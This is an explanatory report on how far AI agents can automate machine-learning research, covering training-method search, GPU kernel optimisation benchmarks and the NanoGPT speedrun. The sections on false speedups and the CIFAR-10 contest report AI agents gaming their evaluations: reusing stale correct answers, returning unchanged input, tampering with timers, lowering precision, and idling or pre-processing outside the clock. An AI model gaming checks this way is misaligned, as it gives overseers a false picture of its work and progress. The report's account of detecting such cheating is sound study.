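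Search suits this kind of problem because it keeps the best result, and a failed idea wastes only GPU time. But the comparison isn't entirely fair to reinforcement learning, because the searches used Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5, all much stronger models than Qwen3-30B. Only Opus kept finding better ideas, while the other two levelled off early.

Much of what the search found was also tuning. Sonnet's winning mathematics program removed parts of the standard GRPO objective and then carefully tuned the settings. On pretraining, Opus's best algorithmic idea reached a loss of 3.141, but its best tuning idea reached 3.147, about 95% of the same improvement. Most of the ideas were algorithmic, and some closely resembled methods published in the previous few months. On pretraining, the algorithmic ideas were worse on average than the tuning ideas.

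### When small tests give the wrong answer

Si and colleagues didn't test whether their winning ideas would help larger models. Small tests can overstate or understate a method's gain at larger scales, because the gain may shrink or grow with compute. The table shows compute-equivalent gains for three invented methods.

| Method | At 10¹⁹ operations | At 10²¹ | At 10²⁵ |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: gain stays the same | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
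| B: gain grows 30% with each tenfold increase | 0.9 | 1.5 | 4.3 |
| C: gain shrinks 10% with each tenfold increase | 1.5 | 1.2 | 0.8 |

A researcher who tests only at 10¹⁹ operations will adopt C and reject B, which is the worst possible choice for a frontier run. An automated system that learns from these scores will repeat the mistake many times.

Strict filtering of training text could be a real example of C, because it may help only small models. According to Epoch AI, Alex Paino, who helped pretrain OpenAI's GPT-4.5, has described many innovations that look good at small scale but disappoint at large scale.

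The value of multi-query attention was easy to miss in small models. A Transformer has many attention heads, which each compare tokens in their own way. While generating text, the model stores every head's keys and values for all earlier tokens. In multi-query attention, the heads share a single set of keys and values. Without sharing, a small model with 12 layers and 12 heads needs only about 37 megabytes to store them for a text of 1,000 tokens, so sharing saves little memory. A model with 32 layers and 32 larger heads that writes 100 replies of 8,000 tokens at once needs about 420 gigabytes, several times the memory of an H100, and sharing reduces this to about 13 gigabytes.

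Josephson (2025) notes in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* that the method's benefits weren't obvious when it appeared in 2019, because researchers tested it mostly on small models. Developers later used it in large models such as Google's PaLM. Josephson's team found no training gain from it in a 165-million-parameter model, but they measured pretraining loss, which wouldn't show a memory saving at any model size. An automated researcher could overlook a method like this because its experiments are too small or because the score it optimises doesn't reflect memory use.

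Some methods do carry over from very small tests. Keller Jordan developed the optimizer Muon in 2024 for the NanoGPT speedrun, where the models have only 124 million parameters. In 2025 the Chinese developers Moonshot AI and Zhipu AI used Muon to train Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5, which are thousands of times larger. Moonshot first needed further experiments on large models, where attention scores grew out of control until it modified Muon.

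Researchers can also look for a trend across several small tests. In the example above, testing method B at 10¹⁹, 10²⁰ and 10²¹ operations would show its gain rising from 0.9 to 1.2 to 1.5. With one seed each, the three runs would take about 32 GPU-days, roughly 110 times as much as the smallest run. Davidson has argued that researchers can extrapolate this way, and that algorithmic progress hasn't slowed even though few groups can afford frontier-scale runs. Josephson accepts much of this but replies that a "small" experiment at a leading company now uses dozens or hundreds of H100s.

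Josephson estimates that perhaps 99% of the cumulative gain has come from methods that need large-scale compute, but the Transformer accounts for most of the total, as it does in Gundlach's breakdown. Josephson's team classified methods largely from published papers and didn't test them at several scales.

### Could training on kernels still help with invention?

A model can get better at inventing training methods without practising it. Reinforcement learning on kernels, mathematics and other checkable problems may teach general skills, such as finding the cause of an error or dropping an approach that isn't working. Forethought thinks much of the value of reinforcement learning probably comes from improvement on tasks outside the training set, but knows of no accepted way to measure it. AI systems' recent proofs of open problems in mathematics suggest models can go well beyond known solutions,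 at least where a computer can check the result. The strong search results from Claude and GPT-5 also fit this view, though those models differ from Qwen3-30B in many other ways.

General skill would also make it less common for every attempt in a group to fail. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that suitable practice can enable a model to solve problems it previously almost never solved. If practice raises the chance of success from one in ten thousand to one in twenty, the share of groups of eight attempts that give a training signal rises from 0.08% to 34%.

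*Max Out GRPO Signal* (2026) describes a more direct method, which gives the model the first part of a known solution and lets it finish. An undiscovered training method has no known solution, but developers could use past discoveries as exercises. These would be realistic practice only if the model had not already seen the discoveries, and most appear in its pretraining text.

Larger experiments would make some inventions easier to recognise. Forethought points out that at today's scale even a badly implemented Transformer would clearly beat an LSTM, perhaps by a factor of 100 instead of 1,000. In the table above, method B's gain of 4.3 at 10²⁵ operations would be obvious from a single run, while the difference at 10¹⁹ could easily be noise. An automated researcher with enough compute could find scale-dependent methods with less skill and fewer repeated runs. With a fixed stock of chips,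 though, it would have to run fewer experiments to make them larger.

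## How good are coding agents at making existing code faster?

In early 2025, language models beat ordinary PyTorch code on fewer than a fifth of kernel-writing problems. By late 2026, agents were writing kernels several times faster than optimised PyTorch, and on a set of eight production kernels they did slightly better on average than specialists. Reported speedups depend heavily on the starting code. Agents have typically gained 10–30% on code that specialists had already tuned. A faster kernel has sometimes done little to speed up the whole program.

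### KernelBench and METR's agent

Ouyang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *KernelBench*, gave language models 250 PyTorch programs and asked for faster versions with the same output. With one attempt per problem, OpenAI's o1 beat PyTorch on 10% of the 100 single operations, 24% of the 100 short sequences of operations and 12% of the 50 complete models. Most failures were programs that crashed or gave wrong answers. When models could see the errors and timings and revise their code, the best result from any model on the sequences rose from 36% to 72%.

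METR's *Measuring Automated Kernel Engineering* (2025) showed that the original KernelBench experiments had understated how much models could speed up code. METR removed 45 flawed tasks from the benchmark, added 14 from recent systems such as DeepSeek-V3, and built an agent that made up to 300 attempts per problem. The agent ran eight attempts at a time and started new ones from the faster earlier results. Using OpenAI's o3-mini, it made the programs 1.81 times faster on average, compared with 1.05 times for the best kernels from the original experiments.

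METR compared its agents' code with plain PyTorch on a single H100 and counted any problem the agent failed as a speedup of 1. The tasks covered running models but not training them. METR estimated that frontier companies put about five engineer-years into optimising how each model architecture runs. Its agents couldn't adapt FlashAttention-2, a kernel written by a specialist, to new constraints.

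The agents were cheap, though. Optimising a program with o3-mini paid for itself after the program had run for 27 hours on an H100, whereas a human kernel engineer often costs thousands of dollars per kernel. That made agents most useful for projects too small to justify hiring a specialist.

### AlphaEvolve and a 1% shorter training run

In May 2025, Google DeepMind announced AlphaEvolve, which uses language models to improve programs through an evolutionary search. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) describes how it works:

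1. An engineer supplies instructions, a starting program and an evaluator that scores programs.
2. The system selects earlier programs from a database and includes them in a prompt.
3. Language models propose changes to the code.
4. The evaluator compiles and scores the new versions.
5. The best correct versions enter the database, and the cycle repeats. The selection also preserves variety, for example in program length, so that the search doesn't only refine the current leader.

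AlphaEvolve's search left the language models' parameters unchanged, as did the evolutionary search by Si and colleagues. One of its targets was a matrix multiplication kernel used to train Google's Gemini models. Google DeepMind (2025) reports that AlphaEvolve found a better way to divide the matrices into blocks, which made the kernel 23% faster and reduced Gemini's training time by 1%. The baseline was strong, since *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) notes that human experts had designed the earlier block sizes.

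A kernel that runs 1.23 times as fast takes 19% less time. If that saved 1% of the whole run's time, then by Amdahl's law the kernel must have taken up about 5% of it (0.01 / 0.19). To make the whole run 1.23 times as fast, AlphaEvolve would have needed to speed up everything else by a similar amount, including the communication between chips.

A 1% saving is worth a lot of money at Google's scale, but it is small compared with other software progress. If better methods and data reduce the operations needed for training threefold a year, they save another 1% about every three days. Google DeepMind also says that AlphaEvolve cut kernel optimisation from weeks of expert effort to days of automated experiments. *KernelEvolve* (2025), which describes a similar system at Meta, reports a reduction from weeks to hours. Engineers could therefore tune many more kernels, including ones that take up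 too little of a training run's time to justify weeks of work.

An agent can also speed up individual kernels without making the whole program faster. *KernelOPT* (2026) gives results for individual kernels in 126 KernelBench-style problems. In 37 of them, the agent made at least one kernel more than 3% faster when timed alone, but the final program was no faster than the original. Possible causes include the time spent launching kernels and converting data between the layouts that different kernels expect.

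### False speedups

Some of the largest reported speedups came from kernels that skipped the computation they were supposed to do. In early 2025 the Tokyo company Sakana AI reported that its AI CUDA Engineer had sped up 186 of 250 tasks by a median of 1.52 times, and a few by 50 times or more, compared with PyTorch. An outside programmer then traced a claimed 100-fold speedup to a flaw in the evaluation, and Sakana corrected its claims. The kernel was reusing memory in which the reference program had left the right answer (Qu, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *CompoundingKernel*). METR removed from its own study one suspiciously fast result that probably had the same cause.

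This is reward hacking, and stronger models do it too. *KernelBench-Verified* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports on a kernel that GPT-5.5 wrote for ReLU, an operation that replaces negative numbers with zero. The kernel returned its input unchanged, but it passed because none of the test inputs were negative, and it scored a 374-fold speedup. *SOL-ExecBench* (Lin, Modi and colleagues, 2026), which describes a benchmark built by NVIDIA, reports that the benchmark's checks rejected 589 submissions from NVIDIA's own agents, or 14.5% of the total. The most common trick was to compute with less precision than the task required. Other kernels interfered with the timer, did work where the timer couldn't detect it, or returned answers saved from an earlier run.

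Newer benchmarks make these tricks harder. Zhang's team tests each kernel on hidden inputs that are larger, smaller or negative. NVIDIA's evaluator gives a kernel fresh copies of its inputs at new memory addresses, checks that the timing functions are unchanged, and has a language model read the code for signs of cheating. A kernel that appears to beat the hardware's theoretical limit triggers an inspection. In *HPCAgent-Bench* (Budanaz, Paleari and colleagues, 2026), a judge outside the agent's control tests 689 kernels on hidden inputs. Agents still achieved speedups of up to 4.2 times over compilers that parallelise code automatically.

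Passing these tests doesn't prove that a kernel is correct. Qu's team looked for tools that could prove it, but the best one covered only about 16% of their problems. The kernels their agents wrote have a median length of about 7,000 lines, so people can't check them as fast as agents write them.

### A faster baseline can erase the speedup

Even a speedup achieved without cheating can come mostly from a slow baseline. KernelBench originally compared kernels with PyTorch running in a slow 32-bit mode. On recent NVIDIA chips, users can change one setting to run 32-bit matrix multiplications on much faster circuits, with little loss of accuracy. Zhang's team turned this setting on for the baseline and added the hidden tests. After both changes, the average speedup of GPT-5.5, the best of seven models, fell from 1.43 to 0.88, so its kernels were slower than PyTorch's on average.

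These models had five independent tries at each problem and couldn't test or revise their code, so the result is weak evidence of what agents can do. But changing one line in the baseline can turn an apparent speedup into a slowdown. On sequences of operations, the faster baseline alone reduced GPT-5.5's speedup from 1.67 to 0.88.

The size of the test problems matters too. In *KernelBench v0.1*, an update from the benchmark's creators at Stanford's Scaling Intelligence Lab, a ReLU test that used to take 0.013 milliseconds takes about 7 milliseconds. Tests as short as the old one barely show differences in how well kernels use memory or arithmetic units.

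Ordinary PyTorch code also leaves a lot of room for speedup. *SOLAR* (2026) estimates that KernelBench's PyTorch programs take on average 4.3 times the hardware's minimum time for single operations, 21.6 times for sequences of operations and 54.6 times for complete models. If an agent doubled the speed of a complete model with that average gap, the model would still take about 27 times the minimum.

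### How close are agents to the hardware limit?

SOL-ExecBench measures kernels against this limit directly. It has 235 problems drawn from 124 real AI models, and the tests run on NVIDIA's B200 chip. For each problem, a program counts the arithmetic and the memory traffic that a perfect kernel would need, then uses the roofline model to calculate the shortest possible running time. The score is:

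score = (baseline − limit) / ((kernel − limit) + (baseline − limit))

Each term is a running time. If the baseline takes 10 milliseconds and the limit is 1 millisecond, a kernel that takes 2.5 milliseconds scores 9 / (1.5 + 9) = 0.86. Matching the baseline scores 0.5, and reaching the limit scores 1.

Lin and colleagues first used the plain PyTorch programs as the baseline. Their agents' median score was 0.732, which corresponds to closing 63% of the gap between PyTorch and the limit. A kernel's speedup over PyTorch was almost uncorrelated (0.10) with how far it remained from the limit. Some kernels were ten times as fast as PyTorch but still more than ten times slower than the limit.

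For the public contest, NVIDIA made the baseline harder to beat by having agents optimise the programs using only PyTorch and standard Python packages. Qu's team at Amazon then entered CompoundingKernel, a system that ran more than a thousand agents at once, all using Claude Opus 5.5. By 11 November 2026 it ranked first on all three public boards it had entered. Across 209 problems, its kernels were on average 4.40 times as fast as NVIDIA's baseline, with a median of 3.78 times.

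The contest site also gives the speedup a perfect kernel would achieve on each board, so readers can calculate how much more speedup is possible.

| Problems | Perfect kernel, speedup over baseline | CompoundingKernel, speedup over baseline | Factor remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single operations (94) | about 10 | 4.04 | 2.5 |
| Several operations combined (82) | about 10 | 3.62 | 2.8 |
| Low-precision arithmetic (33) | about 38 | 9.19 | 4.1 |

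The agents had covered roughly 60% of the distance to the limit on each board, measured in doublings of speed. The real room for improvement is uncertain. It could be smaller than this implies, because chips can slow down when they get hot or reach their power limit, which may make a perfect score impossible, or larger, because the calculation ignores shortcuts that depend on the particular numbers in the input. Other entrants held first place on 120 of the 209 problems, so the best known kernels are closer to the limit than CompoundingKernel's.

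These speedups probably overstate the gain for a company that already uses good kernels. Qu and colleagues expect a smaller improvement when they install their kernels in the software that runs complete models, because that software already uses well-tuned libraries. Comparing with weaker code again gives a larger speedup. On Amazon's own machines, the kernels were 11.2 times as fast as code from PyTorch's standard compiler, mostly because that code is about half as fast as NVIDIA's baseline.

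### Why more agents didn't mean more progress

For each problem, CompoundingKernel keeps an archive of every correct kernel. A controlling agent reads the archive, either picks a kernel to develop further or proposes a new design, and gives each of several other agents one change to try. Those agents write and compile the code, then time it on a GPU.

Keeping slower kernels proved useful. On one low-precision problem, the search had reached a speedup of 9.71 when the controller requested a different attention kernel. The first version reduced the speedup to 1.52, so a system that kept only its fastest kernel would have discarded it. A repair brought the speedup back to 7.10, and another agent then combined the new attention with the best code found elsewhere and reached 13.97. The search eventually reached 27.36, and 93% of all the kernels it tried on this problem descended from that slow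 first version.

Testing was the bottleneck. Early in the run, each agent reserved a GPU while it compiled code and waited for a command shell to start. About five requests were waiting for each GPU, but the GPUs were busy only 13% of the time. With human approval, monitoring agents moved compilation out of the reserved time and made several other fixes. The search then evaluated 3.6 times as many kernels per hour on the same GPUs.

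The number of reliable tests mattered more than how cleverly the search was directed. The controlling agent beat a fixed search rule on 35 of 38 problems in the same amount of time, but it made 2.4 times as many correct attempts. When both made the same number of attempts, the agent did better on only 15 problems. Making agents read reference material about kernel writing had no measurable benefit. Budanaz and colleagues similarly found that added tools and instructions significantly changed the speedup in only 2 of 40 comparisons.

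Qu and colleagues haven't tested this explanation by varying the number of agents. If they are right, a company with a fixed stock of chips can't get faster kernels just by running more agents, because kernel tests need the same GPUs as training runs and other experiments. Returns also fell quickly, with the first 2% of the kernels tested delivering 81% of the improvement over each problem's first correct kernel.

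### Agents against specialists

METR's agents in early 2025 never wrote kernels as sophisticated as the best human ones, but by mid-2026 some models could. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, reports in his newsletter *Import AI 464* that Claude Fable wrote a "megakernel", a single kernel that does all the work of generating a token. On one test, it ran 18.71 times as fast as an optimised PyTorch program, compared with 14.4 times for Claude Opus 4.8 and 4.34 times for GPT-5.5. The other high-scoring entries used 4 to 14 separate kernels per token.

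*MaxKernel* (Wang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google system that uses Gemini 3.1 Pro to write kernels for TPUs. The system plans a change, writes and tests the code, adjusts settings such as block sizes, and uses performance measurements to plan the next change. On 50 tasks from the JAXBench benchmark, its kernels were on average 1.62 times as fast as the output of XLA, Google's compiler. This average counts any kernel slower than XLA's output as 1.

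Specialists had already written kernels for eight of these tasks. The table shows how much faster their kernels and MaxKernel's were than XLA's. MaxKernel's figures are for the fastest kernel from five independent searches.

| Kernel | Specialists | MaxKernel |
|---|---|---|
| FlashAttention | 2.47 | 2.37 |
| Grouped-query attention | 2.40 | 2.51 |
| Multi-head latent attention | 4.26 | 3.87 |
| Sparse attention | 2.45 | 5.03 |
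| Paged attention | 2.41 | 6.74 |
| Ragged paged attention | 4.65 | 1.42 |
| Plain matrix multiplication | 1.03 | 1.03 |
| Grouped matrix multiplication | 1.69 | 2.39 |
| Average | 2.43 | 2.69 |

Wang and colleagues give lower average speedups in their introduction, 2.32 for MaxKernel and 2.02 for the specialists. By either pair of figures, MaxKernel's kernels were 11–15% faster than the specialists' on average. *JAXBench* (2026) described the specialists' kernels as upper bounds, but MaxKernel beat them on four of the eight tasks.

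Results on individual tasks differ widely from the averages, in both directions. MaxKernel's kernel was nearly three times as fast as the specialists' on paged attention but less than a third as fast on ragged paged attention. Using the faster kernel for each task would give an average speedup of about 3.2 times over XLA, which is 1.3 times the speedup from the specialists' kernels alone. That is probably the more useful figure for a company, since it can keep its existing kernels where they are faster.

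Neither MaxKernel nor the specialists could make plain matrix multiplication more than 3% faster than XLA's version. Large models spend most of their arithmetic on matrix multiplication, so this limits the speedup a training run can get from better kernels. The larger gains were in attention and other operations that compilers handle less well. In a separate test on a newer model design, Wang's team made a training step run 4.7 times as fast as it did in an ordinary program. They gained only about 9% over a specialist's kernel for multi-head latent attention.

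### Anthropic's training-code test

Anthropic gives every model it releases the same program, which trains a small AI model, and asks for the fastest version that still passes a fixed set of correctness checks. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the average speedup over the starting code rose from about 3× for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 to about 52× for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. A skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to reach 4×.

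The starting code never changes, so this test is better evidence of a trend than a comparison of different kernel benchmarks. It shows a 17-fold improvement in 11 months. It doesn't show that Claude is 13 times better than people at this work, because the human figure isn't a limit on what people can do. Anthropic gives no estimate of the speedup a specialist could reach in a month.

Anthropic describes Claude as rewriting the code, running it and timing it. The rewrites could include better kernels, more parallel work or the removal of unnecessary calculations. The correctness checks presumably limit how far Claude can change the training method, so most of the gain would come from systems improvements. If all of it did, the starting code used at most 1/52, or about 2%, of the hardware's usable peak. A frontier run at 40% utilisation could gain at most a factor of 2.5 from systems improvements.

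If the checks only require the trained model to reach a certain quality, some of the gain could instead come from tuning or new methods that need fewer operations. Anthropic could settle this by publishing how many operations the program performs before and after Claude's changes. If the number has hardly changed, the hardware will limit further gains on the test.

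## What do training speed contests show about people and agents?

In public contests to train a small model as quickly as possible, people have gained most of their speedup by importing or adapting existing ideas. Agents can now do much of this work too. In 2026, agents working alone made one heavily optimised program 1–1.5% faster. In a contest limited to optimizers, the best model made about 80% as much progress over the baseline as people had. None of these agents produced a fundamentally new method, but very few human records introduced one either.

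### The NanoGPT speedrun

Contestants in the NanoGPT speedrun train a language model with 124 million parameters, the size of the smallest GPT-2, on eight H100 GPUs. The clock stops when the model's loss on a held-out sample of web text falls to 3.28. *Modded-NanoGPT* (Jordan, 2024) takes this target from Karpathy's reproduction of GPT-2, which reached it in 45 minutes.

The rules allow almost any change except to the training and test text, so records must come from systems work, tuning or new methods rather than better data. Because the final loss varies with the seed, contestants must submit enough runs to show at the 1% significance level that their average loss meets the target.

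Contestants publish the code for nearly every record, so anyone can check where the gains came from. By early 2025 the training time had fallen 15-fold, to 3 minutes. The number of tokens needed had fallen about 14-fold, from 10 billion to 0.73 billion, so the GPUs were processing tokens only about 1.1 times as fast as at the start. This agrees with Gundlach's estimate for systems work, but it understates what that work achieved. Three of the 2024 records look like pure systems gains: dividing the optimizer's calculations among the GPUs, upgrading PyTorch, and storing intermediate results in 16 bits. Together they made training 1.33 times faster. Other changes must have slowed the processing of each token, and systems work made up for the slowdown.

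Some of the speedup carries over to larger models. Jordan scaled the October 2024 program up to 1.5 billion parameters, and it matched the largest GPT-2 on a test of common sense at 40% of the cost of Karpathy's version. This 2.5-fold gain is smaller than the gain of about 3.5-fold at the original size. Jordan accepts that some of the contest's tricks probably won't work at scale, especially those that impose extra structure on the network.

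### Where the ideas came from

In April 2026, METR classified the 77 records set since May 2024, which had cut training time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold speedup. A researcher used Claude Code to read each change and judge where its main idea came from.

| Origin of the idea | Example | Combined speedup | Share of doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imported: an existing technique, applied directly | The FlashAttention-3 library | 6.7 | 55% |
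| Adapted: an existing technique, substantially modified | Skip connections in the pattern of U-Net, an image network | 3.0 | 32% |
| Invented: an idea that began in the speedrun | The Muon optimizer | 1.6 | 14% |

METR also rated how obvious each idea was. Shallow and moderate ideas together sped up training by a factor of about 21, while deep ideas and breakthroughs contributed only a further factor of about 1.5. One of the largest gains, a 30% increase in training speed, came from adopting FlexAttention, a newly released PyTorch feature for writing efficient attention code. The feature is sophisticated, but the contestant mostly had to switch to it. By comparison, Muon, which METR rates as a breakthrough, cut training time from 31.4 to 24.9 minutes, a factor of 1.26.

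Contestants invented more of their own methods once they had caught up with published research. Muon was the only invention among the first 20 records, but a third of the later records came from inventions. People reduced the record time by another 20% in the second half of 2025, and many of their improvements had not appeared outside the contest's code, according to *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months*.

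### From copying records to setting them

In 2025, agents struggled even to repeat what people had done. Zhao, Magka and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark*, gave agents the code for one record and asked them to match the next. The score was the fraction of the human speedup they recovered:

fraction recovered = (old record − agent's time) / (old record − next record)

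FlexAttention reduced the record from 7.2 to 5.03 minutes, so an agent that started from 7.2 and reached 6.8 would score 0.4 / 2.17, or 18%. Without hints, no combination of model and search method averaged more than 20% over the 19 tasks. Agents still had trouble when they were given pseudocode or a short paper describing the improvement. The models tested were o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which are all old now.

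By March 2026, the official history credited four records to agents, each together with a person.

| Record | Agent | Change | Kind of gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | Hiverge | Distributed training, and gates on skip connections | Systems and new method |
| 60 | Locus | A kernel that combines several steps of the loss calculation | Systems |
| 69 | Aster | Better memory access in a kernel | Systems |
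| 72 | Station | A higher minimum learning rate, and shorter texts early in training | Tuning |

Station also discovered that the compiled program had been ignoring one of its settings, a bug that people had missed for months.

METR rates all four changes as shallow or moderate, and none as invented, but doesn't conclude that agents have shallower ideas than people. Recent human records look similar. People invented something in about one in three of the later records, and if agents did so at the same rate, four records in a row would include no invention about 20% of the time. The records also don't show how closely people directed the agents, how much computing power the agents used or how many of their attempts failed.

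### How much human work can an agent replace?

METR ran its own agents on the speedrun to measure failures and costs as well as successes, and published the results in July 2026. It compared agents with people by estimating an "expenditure horizon", the budget at which an agent and a person would achieve the same improvement. Agents achieve more than people on budgets below the horizon and less on budgets above it.

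Such a crossing point exists only if agents run out of improvements sooner than people do. METR explains why they might with an "apple-picking" model, in which agents can find only some kinds of improvement. An apple picker who can reach only the low branches may work faster than someone with a ladder, but soon has nothing left to pick, so paying for a second trip brings in few extra apples. The model also implies that agents will find less to improve in a program that other agents have already worked on.

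To estimate the cost of people's improvements, METR interviewed two leading contestants about six of their records. The six records took about 142 hours in total and made training 9.8% faster, or roughly 14 hours for each 1%. METR also used a language model to estimate the work behind every record, then scaled up the estimates because they were too low for the six records with known times. METR settled on about 16 hours per 1%, or about $2,500 at $150 an hour.

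This excludes GPU costs, but those were small for people. One contestant spent about $3,000 on computing for 18 records, or less than $200 each, while a typical record in the interviews took more than $3,000 worth of time. "The bottleneck was ideas, not compute," one contestant said. Most of the time went on ideas that failed. One contestant tried about 30 over three days before finding one that worked.

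The cost of each 1% improvement stayed about the same while the record fell from 3 minutes to 1.5 minutes. That is surprising, because improvements usually get harder to find as the easy ones run out. METR doubts that the cost would stay constant over a wider range.

METR then gave six models up to five days and $10,000 each, with access to 32 H100s per agent. The agents started from record 78, which took 85.56 seconds. An agent that tries hundreds of variants and keeps the fastest will sometimes keep one that was fast by chance, so METR reran the claimed improvements at least 40 times. All the progress reported by GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 turned out to be noise. The best two models made real but small improvements.

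| | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Speedup after reruns | about 1.5% | about 1% |
| Share of the speedup worth adopting | about 60% | about 50% |
| Expenditure horizon | $3,300 | $2,300 |

At METR's estimate of human costs, people would have achieved a 4% speedup for $10,000. Experiments made up 70–90% of the cost of most agent runs, and METR thinks a better setup would be much cheaper. It doesn't expect lower costs to change the horizons much, because the agents had mostly stopped finding improvements.

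The dollar figures depend heavily on the estimate of what a 1% improvement costs people. At $1,000, Opus 4.8's horizon is $120, and at $10,000, it is $14,400. The measured speedups don't depend on that estimate, so they are better evidence of what the agents could do.

The contest's maintainer judged which changes were worth adopting and most liked GPT-5.5's faster way of loading training text, a systems gain the model found by studying how long each step took. Opus 4.8 got most of its speedup by shortening the training schedule and giving more of it to the final stage, which trains on longer texts. The maintainer rejected several changes that worked only because they were fitted to the exact target loss of 3.28, such as freezing part of the network once the loss was within 0.001 of it. Most of the rest was "fiddling with knobs" and unlikely to help other models. GPT-5.5 tried about 650 variants,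 largely different values of the same few settings.

METR had first started the agents from record 12, but discarded those runs as evidence because the models had prior knowledge of some of the answers. Opus 4.7 wrote that it would apply "known speedrun improvements" and named one from a later record. When METR asked the models about records after number 78, none showed knowledge of them.

### Contests for better optimizers

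One track of the speedrun separates tuning and new methods from systems work. The model and text are fixed, and contestants can change only the optimizer, its settings, the schedule and the initial parameters. The score is the number of training steps needed to reach a loss of 3.28, however long each step takes, so a faster kernel doesn't help.

*Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026), by the AI company Prime Intellect, describes running GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on this track for two weeks, with about 10,000 training runs. Opus reached 2,930 steps, compared with the human record of 2,990 at the time. But the agents could read other contestants' code, and Opus's winning program included Contra-Muon, a human contestant's variant of Muon. Staff also intervened about 100 times, mostly to check on progress. In one phase, Prime Intellect required every idea to be new, and neither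 agent could improve on the baseline.

Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*, from August 2026, describes a larger test without internet access. It covered 153 runs of 18 models, and each run used eight H200 GPUs. The agents started from a tuned baseline of 3,290 steps and knew only that a better method existed. People had reached 2,600 steps.

| Model | Steps after 24 hours | Best result | Share of the human improvement | Days |
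|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 3,010 | 2,726 | 82% | 8.7 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 3,045 | 2,920 | 54% | 2.9 |
| Kimi K3 | 3,125 | 2,930 | 52% | 3.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3,180 | 3,018 | 39% | 3.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3,160 | 3,042 | 36% | 6.1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 3,234 | 3,234 | 8% | 1.1 |

The total gains are modest. If every step took the same amount of arithmetic, the compute-equivalent gain would be 1.21 for Fable's changes and 1.27 for the human record. More complicated optimizers do more arithmetic per step, so the real savings are probably smaller.

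Fable's lead over Opus 5 is also less certain than it looks. After 24 hours the two were only 35 steps apart, while two runs of the same model typically differed by 54. Prime Intellect ran at least three copies of most models and continued only the most promising. Fable's run also lasted three times as long as Opus 5's, though extra time doesn't guarantee progress, since GPT-5.6 Sol ran for six days and ended well behind both.

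GPT-5.5's result suggests how much the earlier agents relied on other contestants' ideas. It got down to about 2,950 steps in May, when it could read their code, but only to 3,234 in August, when it could not. The May search was also much longer and had some human help, so the lack of outside ideas explains only part of the difference.

### What the best models did differently

Prime Intellect found no fundamentally new method in any of the 153 runs. Almost every model came up with the same winning ideas, such as limiting the size of updates, keeping the learning rate high for longer and averaging the parameters near the end of training. The best models did better because they ran and interpreted their experiments more carefully.

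Noise makes ideas hard to test, because a good idea may improve the loss by less than the usual difference between two runs. Weaker models often rejected an idea after a single run or mistook their own bugs for evidence against it. Grok 4.5 twice discarded a useful form of normalisation because of its own scaling error. Stronger models repeated borderline tests with three seeds and did the eight runs needed to claim a record only when success looked likely.

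In 42 of about 100 runs, the agent discovered that the loss changes slightly even when a program runs twice with the same seed, because GPU arithmetic isn't perfectly repeatable. These changes are much smaller than the differences between seeds. An agent can therefore test two optimizers with the same seed, so that both start with the same parameters, and detect smaller improvements than it could with different seeds and the same amount of compute.

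The best models also retested old ideas as the program changed. Kimi K3 removed two components that had helped set its previous record, after a new kind of normalisation made them useless. When Fable could no longer find single changes that helped, it tried pairs that were harmful separately but useful together. One such late retest saved 31 steps. Small improvements interact, as Gundlach also found in ablations, so an agent that tests each change only once will miss some gains and keep parts it no longer needs.

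The agents in the May experiment had rarely removed anything. Prime Intellect had Opus prune its final program and retune some settings, which saved about 20 steps.

### Overlooked improvements in other programs

Agents have found larger gains in programs that fewer people had competed to improve. In early 2026, Karpathy had an agent work on nanochat's training code for two days, in a project he called autoresearch. The agent changed the code, trained a small model for up to five minutes, and kept the change if the loss improved. Fortune (2026) reported that it ran 700 experiments and found 20 improvements, which together made a larger model train 11% faster.

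That larger model matched GPT-2 after 1.80 hours of training instead of 2.02, according to adlrocha's *Auto-research*. It had twice as many layers as the one the agent practised on, so the gains held through at least a small increase in scale. One improvement was to add regularisation, which discourages extreme parameter values, to a set of extra embeddings. The developers had overlooked this despite tuning nanochat for months. Finding it took patience more than originality, like Station's discovery of the ignored setting.

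In an image recognition contest, an agent found a substantial idea that earlier contestants had missed, which is rare. The task is to train a network to classify the small photographs in the CIFAR-10 dataset with 94% accuracy, using one A100 GPU. Hiverge, the company behind NanoGPT record 32, had set the record of 1.98 seconds. Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 each had five tries at beating it, with up to 100 million tokens per try and no internet access.

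Only Fable succeeded. It trained on images of 24 × 24 pixels, then 28 × 28, then the full 32 × 32 for the rest of the run. Smaller images contain less information, so the network needed slightly more training, but each early step took much less compute. With some systems improvements, this reduced the time to 1.828 seconds, a gain of 7.6%. The technique is common in contests with larger images, but nobody had used it in the public CIFAR records. The other two models had considered it but not tried it. Opus 4.8 wrongly concluded that an existing record already used something similar.

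Fable also did a lot of reward hacking. The test's timer showed a 22% improvement, almost three times the real one, so a company that relied on it would have greatly overestimated its progress. Fable prepared training images before the clock started, submitted the same program repeatedly in the hope of getting a faster machine, and left the GPU idle for 60 seconds so that it would be cool when timing began. It often did this kind of thing after it had declared its work finished and the test had prompted it to continue.

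### Is recombining known ideas a weakness?

Importing and adapting known ideas produced about 86% of the doublings in the human speedrun, so agents that only recombine ideas could still contribute a lot. METR also uses a looser standard for originality than Prime Intellect. METR counts Bigram Hash Embedding, which stores extra information about pairs of neighbouring tokens, as an invention, although the method combines a 2017 technique with ideas from DeepSeek. Prime Intellect looked for fundamentally new methods, and few human records would qualify. The code from Prime Intellect's agents is public, so METR could apply its labels to Fable's run for a fairer comparison.

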